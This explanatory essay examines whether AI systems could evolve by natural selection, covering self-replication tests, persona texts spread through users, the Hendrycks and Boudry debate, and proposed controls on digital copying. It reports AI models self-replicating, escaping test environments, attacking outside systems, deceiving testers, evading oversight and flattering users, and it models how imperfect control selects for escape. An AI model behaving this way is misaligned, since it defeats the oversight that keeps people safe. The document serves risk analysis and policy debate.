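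Smaller models would be harder to notice. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models could spread among cheap household devices, such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable model, completed the sequence in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

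Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news article on the study, notes that the most complete result came from simulated devices without normal protection. Anthropic has not demonstrated a system that spreads among real consumer devices. Reproduction would also be slow, since preparing a new device to run the model took a smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours.

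A lineage grows only if each copy leaves more than one lasting copy on average. If a copy can try n machines before somebody deletes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition is

nq > 1.

At the 81 per cent success rate from Palisade's laboratory, a copy would need two attempts to produce more than one new copy on average. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, it would need more than 100, and each attempt would give defenders another chance to find it. A high success rate in a test is therefore weak evidence of growth unless we also know how long copies survive.

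Even a successful lineage might have little computing power. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a very large network of hijacked devices could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, with the combined power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 1/3,300 of a processor per copy. One copy would reach that number in about 17 doublings, which would take seven weeks at three days per doubling if nobody intervened. The copies would still depend on people to make the devices and supply the electricity, so m, the capacity that needs no humans in the earlier toy model, would stay close to zero.

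AI agents also reached outside systems during tests in 2026. In one case, according to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model escaped a closed environment and messaged a researcher's phone. An escape counts as reproduction only if a copy keeps running outside, and Futurism's account mentions no lasting copy.

### Malware and the source of variation

Self-spreading code is much older than language models. O'Reilly notes that malware, software made to damage or exploit computers, has copied itself between machines for decades. Its versions plausibly undergo selection, but it is less obvious where those versions come from.

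People probably write most changes to programs, since copying errors are rare. Suppose a program of one megabyte, or eight million bits, is copied with an error rate of 10⁻¹² per bit, which is within the range Gillings and colleagues give for digital code. One copy in 125,000 would contain an error. Most of those errors would either have no effect or break the program.

Some computer viruses are exceptions. In the 1990s, some viruses that spread inside Word documents picked up errors during copying, and a few of the damaged versions could still spread. Other viruses change their own code every time they copy themselves, but a person wrote the routine that makes the changes, and it mainly disguises the virus rather than giving it new abilities.

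Mirai, a program that hijacked internet-connected devices in 2016, could reach only the devices for which its makers had prepared an attack in advance, according to Centrum.cz. After the code became public, other people wrote new versions. Malware can therefore evolve by selection while depending on human authors for new abilities, much as crops depend on breeders to cross them.

Language models could reduce this dependence. Centrum.cz describes an academic paper from June 2026 about a worm, or self-copying program, that generated a different attack for each machine it encountered. Its makers kept it inside an isolated network. The variation in such a program comes from neither a human author nor a copying error.

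The Anthropic study also found that copies could inherit what earlier copies had learned. According to Centrum.cz, a model with nine billion weights succeeded in preparing a device 45 per cent of the time. When each generation passed notes to the next, the rate rose to between 61 and 84 per cent. This improvement did not require any change to the weights. The result fits Gillings and colleagues' description of digital change as Lamarckian.

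These notes can also speed up adaptation without selection. A bacterial lineage adapts only when better variants displace worse ones, whereas a single line of programs could improve by recording its failures. But programs would also inherit mistaken notes, and selection might then be needed to remove the lines that carry them.

### Spread through human users

An AI system can also gain copies by influencing the people who control copying. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many paying users complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for them. Users also organised under the name Keep4o to keep the model available.

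The campaign affected GPT-4o's survival more than its reproduction. The model stayed in service but left no new descendants, and its users could not copy it because OpenAI had not published the weights. Lewontin's conditions count survival as well as reproduction, so features that make users attached to a model could raise its fitness. But OpenAI had the final decision on whether to keep offering GPT-4o. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the file can keep using it after the developer stops offering it.

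Chatbot personas, the characters that chatbots adopt in conversation, may spread without any change to a model's weights. Adele Lopez described a group of them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), after searching through hundreds or thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She called them Spiral Personas because many were preoccupied with spirals. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a later version of the article, describes people who post on behalf of chatbots that claim to be sentient and promote a quasi-religious ideology.

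In the proposed cycle, a chatbot adopts the persona during a conversation and persuades its user to post certain text online. Someone else pastes that text into another chatbot, which adopts a similar persona and produces more text for its own user to post. *Persona Parasitology* calls these texts "seeds" and "spores". The text would be the replicator, and the chatbot and its user would copy it together.

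This cycle could meet Lewontin's conditions, since the texts differ, some may lead to more reposting than others, and the new texts may resemble the old ones. Because transmission is horizontal, a text can spread whether or not its users have children, but a persona that left its user unable to post would stop spreading through that person.

The evidence for the cycle is still weak. A search of Reddit finds only people who post, so it can't show how common such personas are among all users. The personas could also be similar because they come from the same model. If that model tends to talk about spirals in long conversations, thousands of users could meet much the same persona without any text passing between them. To test whether the supposed seeds spread the persona, researchers could give chatbots either the seeds or ordinary texts of similar length and style, then compare how often the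 persona appears. They could also check whether small changes in a seed reappear in the texts the chatbots write in response.

It is also unclear whether "parasitic" is the right word. Lopez thinks most cases are parasitic but accepts that many are fairly benign. A commenter on the post suggested that users might think they are giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. That would explain why people repost the texts, but it would not rule out parasitism, since a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick is also caring for what it treats as its young. Whether the term fits depends on whether users end up worse off, which collecting posts cannot establish.

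### Reliance and who benefits

Many more people use AI for company or comfort than take part in persona communities. In the AI Security Institute's survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily.

Such figures measure use, which is weaker evidence of preference than a choice between partners would be. Somebody who confides in a chatbot at night might prefer a friend but have nobody to call. To study partner choice, researchers would have to offer people both human and AI partners, let them switch, and measure how they fared. Partner choice protects people only if they can recognise a bad partner and have a better one available.

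The institute also studied how users reacted when an AI companion became unavailable. A Reddit community for users of Character.AI, which provides chatbot characters, normally had about 33 new posts an hour. During one outage, posting rose to more than 30 times that rate. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep, and some said they had been neglecting responsibilities.

An outage is an unplanned version of the experiments in which biologists remove a symbiont from its host. As with Jeon's amoebae, the distress shows that some users have come to depend on the service, but not that it has improved their lives. The posts also came from people who chose to write about the outage, who may not be typical users.

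Comparing AI with its nearest substitute gives better evidence of benefit. In randomised trials, the institute compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more accurate information and less misinformation, and they improved almost equally, so the chatbot gave no clear advantage over searching. AI may offer a greater advantage in emotional support, since some users have no equally good substitute.

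Reliance can also give AI systems more access to resources. The institute examined over 1,000 public software connections that let AI agents use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let agents carry out transactions as well as read information. An agent that can spend money could in principle pay for computing power, though being allowed to make payments does not mean it is allowed to copy itself.

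None of these results shows that AI systems gain reproductively from human reliance. The clearest beneficiary of a popular AI companion is often the company that sells it. Customers may be happier or lonelier, and the model may have more copies for a while, but the company can replace the model repeatedly while customers depend on the service for years.

### The conditions together

In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" settings, in which humans control AI evolution, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, replied that regulators need measurable signs of the difference. They would check a deployed system for five properties:

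- It can create copies or new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other modifications persist in a form that later versions inherit.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Rewards, user engagement or other pressures favour some variants over others.
- It can act on its environment through browsers, cloud services or other tools.

Rana and Singh ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Shared models already form lineages, with people doing the copying. The evidence for lineages that copy themselves comes from tests, and the observations supporting lineages of persona texts have other possible explanations.

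| Condition | Evidence | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by people | Developers share and modify models on a large scale | Companies for closed models; anyone with the file for open-weight ones |
| Copying without people | Some models complete the whole sequence in simplified tests | Researchers, who give the instructions and set up the machines |
| Inheritance | Fine-tuned models start from their parent's weights, and families share labels | Mostly developers; in one experiment, models also passed on notes |
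| Variation | Licences and tasks change often, usually in the same direction | Mostly developers; agents that modify themselves have a growing part |
| Effect on survival and reproduction | Models leave very unequal numbers of descendants, but the causes are uncertain | Companies and developers, with influence from users |
| Spread of persona texts | Similar texts and personas appear in many Reddit accounts, but descent is unproven | Users who repost them, and companies that can change how chatbots respond |

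## Whether selection will favour AI over humans

People still control most copying of AI systems, but AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to weaken that control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection will shape AI and usually produces selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will spread at our expense. Philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI is more like a domesticated animal, because people decide which systems have successors. In April 2026, biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels took a position between these two, accepting that people still breed AI but warning that current research is bringing uncontrolled evolution closer.

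### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks begins by applying Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so he expects many varied AI agents instead of a single dominant one. Later agents resemble earlier ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments. Some agents also spread more than others because more people adopt or imitate them.

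Competition then influences which agents spread. A company that checks every decision its AI makes is slower than a rival that doesn't, so companies drop the checks once a system has worked well for a while. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their agents never to break the law and others telling theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to do better, though the size of its advantage depends on enforcement. If an illegal deal earns $10 million and the fine is $100 million, the deal is profitable on average only when the chance of a fine is below 10 per cent.

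War could create even stronger pressure. In another of Hendrycks's examples, a country's leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but expect certain defeat if only the enemy uses them. They might accept the risk, even though losing control could kill everyone on Earth.

Hendrycks next argues that selection favours selfish systems, by which he means those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for sparing the cubs would leave fewer copies. Similarly, an AI system that only seems useful, or that is awkward to switch off, may outlast one that is honest and easy to replace.

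This definition is broad. Hendrycks often counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI system takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also includes systems that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable successors. A broader definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but it also makes that conclusion less informative. A clerk who loses a job to software may find another one, so selfishness in this sense need not lead to displacement.

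Cooperation could offset selfishness, so Hendrycks examines the mechanisms that sustain it in nature. One is reciprocity, in which each side helps because it expects help in return. He thinks this would last only while people had something to offer AIs, and notes as a comparison that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Comparative advantage suggests that people would still have something to trade, though it might not earn them enough to live on, as Korinek warned.

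Kin selection gives AI systems no reason to cooperate with people either, because the two are not related. Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness rather than smaller, but his conclusion still holds because the relatedness is zero. Copies of the same model could be as alike as clones, so kin selection might make AI systems cooperate with one another and exclude people. Selection among groups could have the same effect, since groups of only AI systems would outcompete mixed groups unless people contributed something useful.

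AI systems might also learn to be moral, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. An AI system might conclude, for example, that it should maximise the happiness of all sentient beings, and then replace humans with digital minds that need less space and energy.

Unrelated partners can still cooperate. Soybeans cooperate with their root bacteria, for example, and make cheating less beneficial by penalising bacteria that cheat. Hendrycks treats incentives and institutions as remedies that people have to build. Their success depends largely on whether people can withhold something that AI systems need.

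His evidence that competition already makes AI less safe comes from the history of the field. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later programs learned for themselves, and today's language models acquire abilities that surprise their makers. Developers have clearly favoured performance over transparency. Transparency declined much as the soybean varieties lost a defence while breeders selected for other traits, but this does not show that the newer systems are selfish.

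Hendrycks's argument also relies on speed. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person would do 11 days of human thinking in one second. He expects that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. Model lineages on Hugging Face have far fewer generations, although an agent's prompts and notes can change much faster than its weights. In the competition equations, growth rates do not determine which species excludes the other.

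### The warning about evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes a narrower argument. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The article distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

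The article predicts selfishness mainly in the ecosystem scenario, where it says even very simple systems, such as Tierra, reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception. This claim is easier to defend than Hendrycks's because it does not assume that an ordinary market has the same effect as competition in the wild. But the danger then depends on whether AI leaves the breeder scenario. The abstract lists several trends in that direction, including automated searches for better prompts and models, and agents that reward or deploy themselves.

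Such a population could also change quickly. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, AI systems could inherit improvements acquired during use and make further improvements by design. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), Rob Brooks compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes from other lineages. A language model might similarly predict what it needs to survive and then find the code, but it would look for such code only if something in its task, training or earlier evolution directed it towards survival.

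Replicators can do harm without human-level intelligence. The institute's release cites the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without a brain, and *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious damage, especially if they worked together. Boudry agrees that the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence, and *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of one of his essays published in Quillette, calls it a somewhat arbitrary threshold. But rabies evolved over a very long time in the animals it exploits, so the example does not show that a new replicator would become dangerous quickly.

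The release also argues that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". Arithmetic supports this if nothing limits growth. If each copy draws 100 watts, a population that starts with one copy would use the world's entire electricity supply, which averages about 3.2 trillion watts, after about 35 doublings.

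In practice the copies would run out of computers long before then, because people build the computers. This dependence on people also prevented exclusion in the earlier toy model. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* maintains that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, suggests that harm to living things might be minimal because people and AI do best in very different environments. Even then, they would still compete indirectly for land and fuel.

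Szathmáry warns in the release that evolvable AI could bring a new major transition, in which it would replace or at least dominate humans. Brooks is not convinced that current trends amount to such a transition. AI systems are growing and becoming more complex, and teams of agents make it less clear what counts as a single AI, but he points out that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. If AI did replace humans, it would displace them rather than merge with them.

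### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich use a common biological criterion for domestication: human control of reproduction. Animals that regain control of their breeding have gone feral. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems have been fully domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making varied copies of itself.

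Their main objection to Hendrycks is that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. Both wolves and pet dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but the expectation of selfishness comes from animals that breed without human control. Dog breeders often kill aggressive animals or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds have become docile as a result. So even if AI meets Lewontin's conditions, we need to know what the selectors want before we can predict which traits will spread.

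Boudry and Friederich also draw on a later framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith, which treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI is far from the standard biological case because developers borrow features from unrelated systems, make large changes at once, and choose successors for a purpose. Boudry and Friederich consider this deliberate selection the most important difference, because it would determine which variants survived even if the variation were random.

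Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger. If such systems were intelligent enough, Boudry and Friederich expect them to plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. This is not very reassuring, since people would have lost control in either case.

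### Do many human selectors amount to blind selection?

*Evolvable AI* objects that the domestication argument assumes central control. It argues that anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model with public weights, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread, so the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes this passage and replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders. He adds that breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way.

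Data from Hugging Face are partial evidence against that last point, since independent developers there often made the same changes. Many selectors can therefore select in the same direction if they have similar incentives.

Having many selectors also makes it more likely that at least one will act recklessly. If each of 1,000 developers independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of releasing a self-replicating agent in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Even if the variety that Boudry finds reassuring keeps AI systems from all becoming alike, a single developer could still release a dangerous one.

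*Evolvable AI* also points out that selection continues after a developer has made a model docile. Platforms may favour versions that keep users engaged or evade filters, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. Boudry replies that in these cases people are still breeding AI for human purposes, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. Whether people direct the selection makes little difference to the person harmed, but it does affect the remedy. A government can fine a company or prosecute a criminal, but it cannot deter a lineage that spreads without an owner.

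Hendrycks thinks that a competitive market can produce selfish AI even if nobody wants it. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can have results that none of the participants intended, but they deny that this makes selection blind. They cite aviation and nuclear power as competitive industries that became safer because customers, regulators and courts punished unsafe designs. Hendrycks also uses aviation as an example of what regulation can achieve, and reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years.

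How well the comparison with aviation holds depends on who is harmed and whether they notice. Airline passengers are themselves at risk in a crash, and everybody hears about crashes. By contrast, a company that buys a manipulative sales agent gains from the manipulation, while its customers are harmed by it and may never notice. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge other differences, such as the wide range of things AI can do and how little engineers understand of its workings, but they see no reason why these should favour an instinct for self-preservation.

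Market selection does not have to be "blind" to spread traits that harm people. Darwin described unconscious selection, a kind between natural selection and deliberate breeding, in which people change a breed by keeping their favourite animals without any plan to improve it. Buyers can likewise spread a harmful trait without meaning to if they reward something that usually comes with it.

### Selection for intelligence

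Selecting AI for intelligence might make it harder to control. *Evolvable AI* argues that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. It contrasts this with farmers selecting animals for milk, meat or coat colour, none of which affected the farmers' ability to control them. Boudry responds that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them any harder to control.

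Chess programs are a weak test because they only choose moves in a game. The systems that worry Müller, Steels and Szathmáry can write code and use other computers. A commenter on one of Boudry's essays cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The agents did not need an evolved drive to survive to do this, so the incident is evidence that capable agents can be hard to control, but not that selection made them hard to control.

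The first term of the Price equation shows how selection for ability could erode control. If 20 per cent of 50 capable models and 10 per cent of 50 less capable ones evade human oversight, 15 of the 100 models are evasive. If each capable model then leaves three descendants and each of the others leaves one, the evasive share rises to 17.5 per cent in the next generation, although nobody selected for evasion.

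If developers catch and discard half of the evasive models in each group before copying, the share falls to about 10 per cent. But if they catch half in the less capable group and none in the capable group, it rises to 16 per cent. So control does not have to decline as ability increases, provided developers can still detect evasion in their most capable systems.

### Deception and the limits of testing

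Tests are the main way to detect evasion, and Hendrycks expects some systems to deceive the people who test them. He compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. Boudry and Friederich suspect this argument is circular. A system would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from.

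The experiment by Cicala and colleagues shows one way around this objection, because some of their programs evolved to behave differently when tested, even though they had no aims to hide. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce this kind of deception, but argues that it would take many generations in which deceptive systems left more descendants than honest ones. He also argues that AI companies now select against deception by retraining models that deceive.

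His PNAS letter of July 2026, *Domesticated, not feral*, summarises these arguments. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) contend that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. Whether it evolves or comes from training, deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain the ability to reproduce with variation. Deception could then lead to uncontrolled evolution instead of resulting from it.

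Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that current models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text written by people who do. In biology, successful deception helps spread the deceiver's genes, but he says that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on whether its deception works. This seems too strong. Companies decide which versions to release and keep partly by looking at tests and users' reactions, so a version that seems better than it is can have a better chance of being released or kept. OpenAI's short-lived flattering version of GPT-4o may be an example.

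In their letter, Müller and colleagues also argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule with 95 per cent confidence. At a million uses a day, that would be up to 300 failures daily. A system that recognised the tests could fail even more often in use.

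Boudry replies that breeders have always selected on outward traits, without any knowledge of genetics. He and Friederich acknowledge that this carried risks, giving the example of potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. But a poisonous potato could harm only the people who ate it, whereas a company can put the same faulty model on millions of computers in a day.

Müller and colleagues consider the threat close because AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. They cite the Palisade study and a 2025 preprint by Pan and colleagues, which reports self-replication without human intervention. The Palisade study is weaker evidence than their letter implies, because the model was following an instruction in an easy test. Müller and colleagues do say that these results are not yet a consequence of evolution.

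### Does imperfect control breed escape?

According to *Evolvable AI*, any control that is less than 100 per cent effective will select for the ability to get round it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that each round of control removes 99 per cent of ordinary copies of a program but spares a resistant type that starts at one in a million. In a population of about a billion, with no new copies between rounds, the numbers would be:

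| Rounds of control | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,000 |

After three rounds the two types are equally common, and after four almost every remaining copy is resistant. If both types multiplied equally fast between rounds, the numbers would be larger but the proportions would be the same. More effective control would make the change faster. With only 90 per cent removal, the two types would take six rounds to become equally common.

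Imperfect control can succeed if it begins early enough, while the population is still small. Among 10,000 copies, the chance that any is resistant at the start is about 1 per cent. Without resistance, three rounds that each remove 99 per cent of copies leave an average of 0.01 copies, so the population will probably be eliminated.

Reproduction between rounds makes elimination harder. If each survivor grows into R copies before the next round, and control removes a share k of them, an ordinary population shrinks when

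R(1 − k) < 1.

With k = 0.99 and R = 50, the population halves each round. Starting from 10,000, it would produce about 10,000 further copies before dying out. If one new copy in a million is resistant, the chance that a resistant copy ever appears is about 2 per cent. With R = 200, the population doubles each round despite the control, and resistance will probably appear eventually.

The claim in *Evolvable AI* is right about large or growing populations, but imperfect control can eliminate a small one. Health workers eradicated smallpox, for example, without vaccinating everyone. But Boudry mentions it as the only infectious disease that people have eradicated, so such successes are rare.

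For AI, the figure of one in a million could be too high or too low. Digital copies are often exact, so a population might contain no resistant variants, and one security update could stop every copy. But an agent may search for ways around a control rather than depend on random mutation. If one copy in a thousand finds a way, a population of 10,000 contains about ten resistant copies, and they outnumber the ordinary ones after two rounds.

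### What an arms race would look like

Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate and thinks some will probably appear eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have adapted to each other for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. He also points out that people could use docile AI systems to hunt down feral AI.

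The parasites alive today make parasitism look less dangerous to hosts than it is, because parasites that killed off their only host died out with it. A parasite with several hosts can survive the loss of one. The chytrid fungus that kills amphibians, for example, has contributed to the extinction of many species while continuing to live on others. Dependence on people limits computer viruses, but it would not limit AI systems that could maintain their own machines.

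Boudry himself mentions an exception. Humans drove several species of large animal to extinction, which he describes as competition between a uniquely intelligent species and animals that could not match it. He also says that viruses often become less lethal over time, but the phage experiments showed that this depends partly on how a virus spreads. An arms race can also do a lot of damage without a final winner, as with antibiotic resistance.

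Newly feral AI might start out fairly tame. A commenter on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors, and suggests that AI selected for docility would do the same. Boudry similarly points out that the coronavirus behind COVID-19 had evolved in wild animals for a very long time before it infected people, whereas AI has no wild ancestors. *Evolvable AI* had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. In their reply, Müller and colleagues explain that they made the comparison because people knew the possible routes to a pandemic beforehand and could have regulated them more strictly.

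### Controls on digital reproduction

*Evolvable AI* proposes three kinds of control: restricting copying, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception. These correspond to ways biological groups suppress conflict. In an animal's body, for example, most cells cannot start a new body, so a mutant skin cell gains no lasting advantage by multiplying.

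The release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research recommends "absolute and complete" central human control over copying. Such control is no longer possible for models whose weights are already public, but the arithmetic above suggests a less demanding aim: keeping unauthorised copies from leaving more than one lasting copy each, on average. Cloud companies could help by checking who rents their computers, and banks by checking who opens accounts, even if neither catches everyone.

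Central control also needs somebody to enforce it on the developers. In the models by El Mouden and her colleagues, policing starts most easily in small groups. That is somewhat encouraging for agreements among the few companies that can train the largest AI models, but not for rules that need everyone who can download a model to comply. Frank's warning about groups that rely on policing also applies. If companies trust the controls and so build systems that are harder and harder to control, a failure of the controls will do more harm.

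Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could help police one another. Many of them would join people in a coalition against any system that tried to seize power, as groups of humans have resisted would-be dictators. He acknowledges that this fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, or if the AI members collude against humans. It would work best if the AI members had different developers and aims, since identical copies might fail or defect together.

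To track variants, Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories and tools as well as changes to the weights. If one variant turned out to be deceptive, its developer could use these records to find and withdraw its descendants. Voluntary records can be unreliable, as the shrinking documentation on Hugging Face shows, and criminals would not keep honest ones. Rana and Singh also propose that agents carry signatures that a developer could revoke, but this would help with criminals only if computing services refused to run unsigned agents.

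Changing selection pressures would work more like the soybean's sanctions. Courts could make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, which would make harmful systems less profitable to copy. Rewards and penalties have to target the right behaviour, though. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and later began pushing children into the river. Tests can similarly reward a system for looking safe, so testers would have to vary them and compare the results with the system's behaviour in use.

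Rana and Singh also propose thresholds for release. A developer could not release an agent that obtained cloud computing or deployed itself without supervision. Agents would have to run in closed environments and pass shutdown tests chosen in advance, and an independent party would log their riskier actions. These rules are easier to enforce than a general distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but most are yes-or-no conditions, so regulators could not use them to judge how close a system is to sustaining a population. Regulators could judge this from an estimate of how many lasting copies each copy leaves, but researchers would need to run realistic trials in isolation to produce that estimate.

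The two sides disagree about how much caution is justified. Müller and colleagues cite the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology, and he blames excessive caution about nuclear power for deaths from air pollution. He allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may justify an exception.

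Both sides nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would block little of value, since very few useful products need to copy themselves without supervision. It would be harder to decide what the ban should cover. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. A ban that covered only copies of model weights would not apply to such a system, even if thousands of later agents inherited its revisions.

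## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans. Since 2023, Rainey has explored a different outcome, in which people and AI systems reproduce together and natural selection acts on the combination. At first he called such a merger likely. He has since become more cautious. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his latest paper explains how biologists could recognise a merger but doesn't predict one.

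### How the argument changed

The 2023 proposal requires no new biology. Children already resemble their parents, so a law would only have to make everyone carry an AI device and make parents copy its contents to their children's devices. The law would act as a scaffold, like the reeds that made bacterial mats reproduce. The devices depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects selection among the human-device pairs to make people increasingly dependent on their devices, until the law is no longer necessary.

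Rainey argues that AI differs from earlier tools because it can learn from a person and immediately influence what that person does next, so the two could adapt to each other much faster than a person and a hammer could. Hammers also affect their owners' survival, and toolmakers pass on their design, but a hammer can hardly respond to its owner.

In 2025 Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg turned from personal devices to AI as a whole. In the opening of *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (reproduced in Bownds 2025), they imagine a global system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI influences whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they receive; people and AI shape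 each other's behaviour; and people rely on AI for memory and decisions. Like the cochlear implants and autopilots that Gillings and colleagues cited, these signs show that people rely on technology, but not that the two reproduce jointly.

Rainey and Hochberg also acknowledge that, unlike the partners that formed the complex cell, AI was never an independently reproducing lineage, because people built it (extract posted by forum user C C, 2025). Rainey's 2026 paper focuses on this difference. He defines an autogenic transition as one in which a lineage produces a new component that later becomes part of what parents pass to their offspring, so that selection acts on the whole combination.

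Biology offers only partial precedents, and none of Rainey's examples is a lineage that produced an unlike partner and then merged with it. When a cell duplicates a gene, the spare copy can take on a new function, but it stays in the same organism. In an earlier draft, Rainey also discussed peroxisomes, small compartments that cells build from their own proteins and pass on when they divide. Peroxisomes have no DNA and no evolutionary interests of their own, so the cell had no conflict to suppress. The bacterial mats that reproduced through their cheats are a closer match, but they united related cells.

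### Three routes

Rainey describes three ways AI might become part of such a unit. He discusses suppressing conflict mainly for AI that reproduces independently, so the other two entries in the last column are inferences from the theory in earlier sections.

| Route | What reproduces | What the next generation inherits | Does selection act on the pair? | Means of suppressing conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
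| AI that persists without reproducing | Humans | Human genes and culture | Only in a borderline case | Human control of the system |
| AI lineages that reproduce | Humans and AI, separately | Each partner's own traits | Only if the same combinations recur | Policing, sanctions, partner choice |
| AI passed from parents to children | The human and the AI together | Human traits and a system derived from the parents' | Yes, if pairs differ in how many children they leave | Transmission from parent to child |

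A persistent AI system changes through retraining. Each version keeps what worked in the last one, so the system can improve for decades without leaving descendants. The system can still affect human evolution. Suppose everyone used the same matchmaking system, and people who followed its advice had more children than those who ignored it. If the tendency to follow advice were heritable, it would spread. The human population would evolve, but there would be no competing human-AI pairs for selection to act on.

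Some persistent systems could last longer than others, and Rainey cites the biologist W. Ford Doolittle's idea that selection can favour things that persist. But if nine of ten systems fail, the survivor is only the most durable of the original ten. Reproduction adds new variants of the survivor for selection to act on.

A borderline case would arise if institutions allowed people to have children only with the involvement of a particular AI system. Two countries might have different systems, each lasting only as long as its country's population. Human births would then affect which system survived, although the systems still would not reproduce. Without such a link, a persistent system gains nothing from its users' children, so people would have to control it directly to prevent it from exploiting them.

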